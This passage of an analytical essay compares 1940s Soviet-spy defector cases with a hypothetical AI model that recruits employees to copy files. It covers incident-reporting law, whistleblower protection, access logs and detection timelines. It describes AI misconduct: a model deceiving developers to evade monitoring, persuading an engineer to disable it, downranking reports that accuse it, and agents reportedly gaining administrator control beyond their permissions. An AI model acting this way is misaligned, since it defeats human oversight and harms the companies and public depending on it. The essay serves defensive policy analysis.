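SB 53 as enacted gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, although an analysis for the California State Assembly counts the 15 days from the incident itself. Under the enacted law, a developer that takes two months to notice an incident has missed no deadline. Kwon said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting in Australia too, where the government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

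SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require that someone is killed or injured because the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) were stolen or its developer lost control of it. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* summarises as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who copied files for an AI system would rarely cause such harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A model that persuaded one of its developer's engineers to switch off its monitoring would probably qualify. If the same model recruited a clerk at a bank, it is unclear whether SB 53 would require either the developer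 or the bank to report it.

New York's final text follows California's closely, so the answer there is probably the same. The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends mostly on harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Its code of practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights. This rule would cover a recruited engineer who stole the weights, but probably not one who only described how the company trained them.

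All of this is inferred from the wording, since no regulator or court seems to have considered such a case. Older laws may apply to what the recruit took. European data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a serious leak of personal data, and American listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material. American officials with security clearances must report contact with suspected foreign intelligence officers and close ties to foreigners. These rules don't cover contact with an AI persona unless the official suspects that a foreign service is behind it.

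Other companies may learn little from the reports. The California Legislature's text exempts the reports from the state's public records law. This is reasonable to a degree, since they could contain trade secrets or help an attacker. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* makes the Office of Emergency Services' first annual report on these incidents due on 1 January 2027.

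### What protects the person who reports?

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the employee who made the report each month on the investigation. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the state, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill.

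An engineer in another department who suspects a colleague would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a crime. EU law gives similar protection to people who report breaches of the AI Act. It also requires employers with an internal reporting channel to acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months.

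None of these laws grants immunity to a recruit who wants to confess, though such a recruit would probably be an employer's best informant. The laws protect people from retaliation for reporting, but someone who has already copied files for an AI system is likely to be more worried about prison. Chambers was in much the same position in 1939, when he wanted a promise from the President and got an unenforceable one from Berle.

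Legal protection may not reassure people who have seen a colleague dismissed after raising a concern. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written an internal memo the year before about the company's security, which he thought far too weak to stop foreign spies. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some board members. By his account, the personnel department gave him a formal warning and called his worries about Chinese espionage racist. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 and, he says, told him the memo was a major reason.

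OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information. He says he shared a planning document with outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that July that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. In both accounts, his warning reached people with the power to act on it, so it fared better than Chambers's did with Berle. But other employees can judge the case only from these two accounts, and some will decide that a memo to the board isn't worth the risk.

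### Vague leads and company records

Vagueness has weakened the most as an obstacle. In 1940 MI5 had no quick way to find out who had read the SIS paper that Krivitsky recognised. Most large companies now record who opens a sensitive file, so a report that names a document and a month could produce a list of suspects in an afternoon. That would make it nearly as useful as the surname was in King's case.

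The records have gaps, though. They show that an account or badge was used, but not necessarily who used it. Ding's badge was used at the office while he was in China. The records may not go back far enough, and they would usually miss an employee's conversations with a chatbot on a personal phone, which may be where the recruiting happens. Some clues would also fit too many people to be much help, as was true of the pipe that Flora Lewis attributed to Krivitsky's Scotsman. "He talks to an AI model for hours every day" might once have singled somebody out, but it wouldn't at an AI company.

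Somebody also has to look. Google's records contained Ding's first uploads for about nineteen months before anyone there noticed them.

### Passing the warning on

Berle would probably have an easier time today within a single institution. A large company has a security team, and its staff usually know how to reach it. The big AI developers now also have legal deadlines, at least for the worst incidents.

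Evidence held by separate institutions may be as hard to combine as ever. The company that runs a chatbot might be able to see the conversation in which it persuades somebody to copy files, and the employer might be able to see the copying, but neither would see both. The chatbot company generally has no duty to search for such conversations or tell an employer about them, and privacy law could make it reluctant to do so. Hugging Face and OpenAI were in a similar position for several days in July, even though both were investigating and talking to each other. Departments might also each leave a report of AI recruitment to another, because security handles theft, personnel handles misconduct, and whoever manages the supplier handles problems with a product.

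### Telling a sound report from a deluded one

Distrust of informants did fairly little damage in the 1940s cases, but it would probably do more now. Claims about what chatbots secretly want are common, and some come from people who are unwell. A true report could sound as strange as Jonathan Gavalas's alleged missions to free his chatbot. A recruit might well think the AI was alive, since the AI could have encouraged that belief to gain his help, but he might still be right about which files he had copied.

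An example with invented numbers suggests that checking a claim in each report works better than judging reports by how they sound. Suppose a company receives 200 reports a year that an AI system has recruited somebody, and two are true. One security officer throws out every report that sounds mad, which removes 90 per cent of the false reports but also half of the true ones. The company then investigates about 20 false reports and 1 true one. A second officer ignores how the reports sound and spends an hour on each, checking one specific claim against the company's records. Assume that this check supports 90 per cent of the true reports and wrongly supports 5 per cent of the false ones. The company then investigates about 10 false reports and an average of 1.8 of the 2 true ones, and the checks take 200 hours.

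The second method resembles Jane Archer's test of Krivitsky with the SIS paper. It fails when a report contains nothing that can be checked, which will be true of many sincere reports.

Automated alarms avoid part of the problem, because nobody has to spend six months checking an informant's background. OpenAI has added real-time monitoring that raises an alarm when a model in training reaches the internet without permission. But people learn to ignore alarms that are usually false, and recruitment through conversation might not trigger one.

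### When the accused model reads the report

A human mole could still sit in the security team, as Philby did at SIS. Companies also use AI models to sort incoming reports, search records and summarise evidence, which creates a new risk. If a company's main model had recruited somebody, a copy of it might be the first to read the accusation, and could rank the report as unimportant or warn the recruit. No case of this is known, and it would require a model that acts consistently across many separate conversations, which today's models may not do. But in July OpenAI's agents gained administrator's control over part of its internal systems before the company understood what they were doing, so investigators can't assume that an agent has no way into their records.

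An accused AI model is easier to keep away from a report than Philby was. Stewart Menzies had no obvious way to know which of his officers to avoid, but when a report accuses a particular model, investigators can use people or another company's model instead. The main difficulty is that staff who do everything with one assistant may paste the report into it out of habit.

### Suspending a person and suspending a model

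An employer needs much less proof than a prosecutor does, and it can act faster than Truman's officials thought they could with White. It can cut off someone's computer accounts in minutes, without a trial or a public explanation, and restore them the next day if the accusation was wrong. Many American private employers can also dismiss people for almost any reason. Employees in Europe and in most civil services have more protection, but their employers can generally still suspend them on full pay during an inquiry. Lack of proof is therefore a much weaker obstacle to removing someone's access to secrets than it was then.

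The evidence for convictions may be stronger today. Prosecutors usually have to show what the defendant knew and intended, and a full transcript could help them do that. Hoover had nothing like one for Silvermaster's friends. But the transcript might instead show that the recruit was deceived and honestly thought he was helping a colleague, and the model that deceived him can't be put on trial.

Competing interests are probably also stronger now. Suspending a model could disrupt a company far more than suspending one engineer, because several departments might stop at once if the company relies on the model for programming, customer service and security. Managers would have good reasons to ask for more evidence first, and some of it would have to come from the model's developer, which has a product to defend. The company might then suspend the employee and leave the model running, which would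 stop that leak but let the model try to recruit someone else.

Governments have their own interests in how a breach is disclosed. While Services Australia was still checking what OpenAI's agent had done, its chief information security officer told the minister's office that he would "seek agreement" that OpenAI publish nothing without mutual consent. Ministerial staff worried that the company would announce the breach first. Some coordination is sensible because an early announcement can help other attackers, but requiring both sides to agree lets either one delay disclosure.

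### An estimate

The ranges below cover the time from the first report to the day the right person loses access at a well-equipped technology company. They are judgements from a handful of cases, and a quarter of real cases might well fall outside them.

| | Named suspect | Unnamed suspect |
|---|---|---|
| The report contains something the employer can check | A few hours to three weeks | One week to three months |
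| It contains nothing the employer can check | One to six months, or never | More than a year, or never |

Both ends of the first range come from Ding's case. Google suspended him on the day it heard about Beijing, but three weeks after it first interviewed him. For an unnamed suspect with a good clue, the best guide is OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI found the Medicare incident among billions of runs within 23 days of recognising its own agents' part in that attack. A search for a person should involve fewer records but more caution, because questioning the wrong colleague does harm. The bottom row is largely guesswork. Ding's thefts went unnoticed for nineteen months with the evidence on file, but Google had no report of any kind to prompt a search.

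A government department would probably take days or weeks longer, judging by the nine days the news about Medicare took to reach the Prime Minister's office. A conviction, if there were one, would take two to four years. Restricting the model could take from a day to many months, depending on how much work relied on it.

### Should the 1940s count at all?

A sceptic could reasonably leave Krivitsky, Chambers and Bentley out of this estimate. Their warnings mattered so much because a meeting between a source and a courier left almost no trace, so officials had to believe someone who had been there. An AI handler works in text. If it runs on a company's servers, every instruction it gives may be recorded there word for word, and investigators could read the recruitment itself instead of arguing about a defector's memory. On this view, the main question now is whether anyone searches the records,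 and the cases from the 1940s offer little evidence about that.

This objection is right about proof, and the estimate already relies on that point. Without the old cases, the range for a named suspect and a checkable report would stay the same, because it comes entirely from Google. The bottom row would be even more of a guess, because the "or never" for an unnamed suspect comes mostly from Maclean.

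It is less convincing about whether anyone would look at the records. The record of the Medicare breach existed from the day it happened, but OpenAI found the breach only after a different incident prompted the company to look. A recruiter could also run on the recruit's own computer or on a server its operators control, so that nobody else would hold a record. The employer would then have no conversation to search, and might have to wait for the recruit to come forward, as the FBI waited for Bentley.
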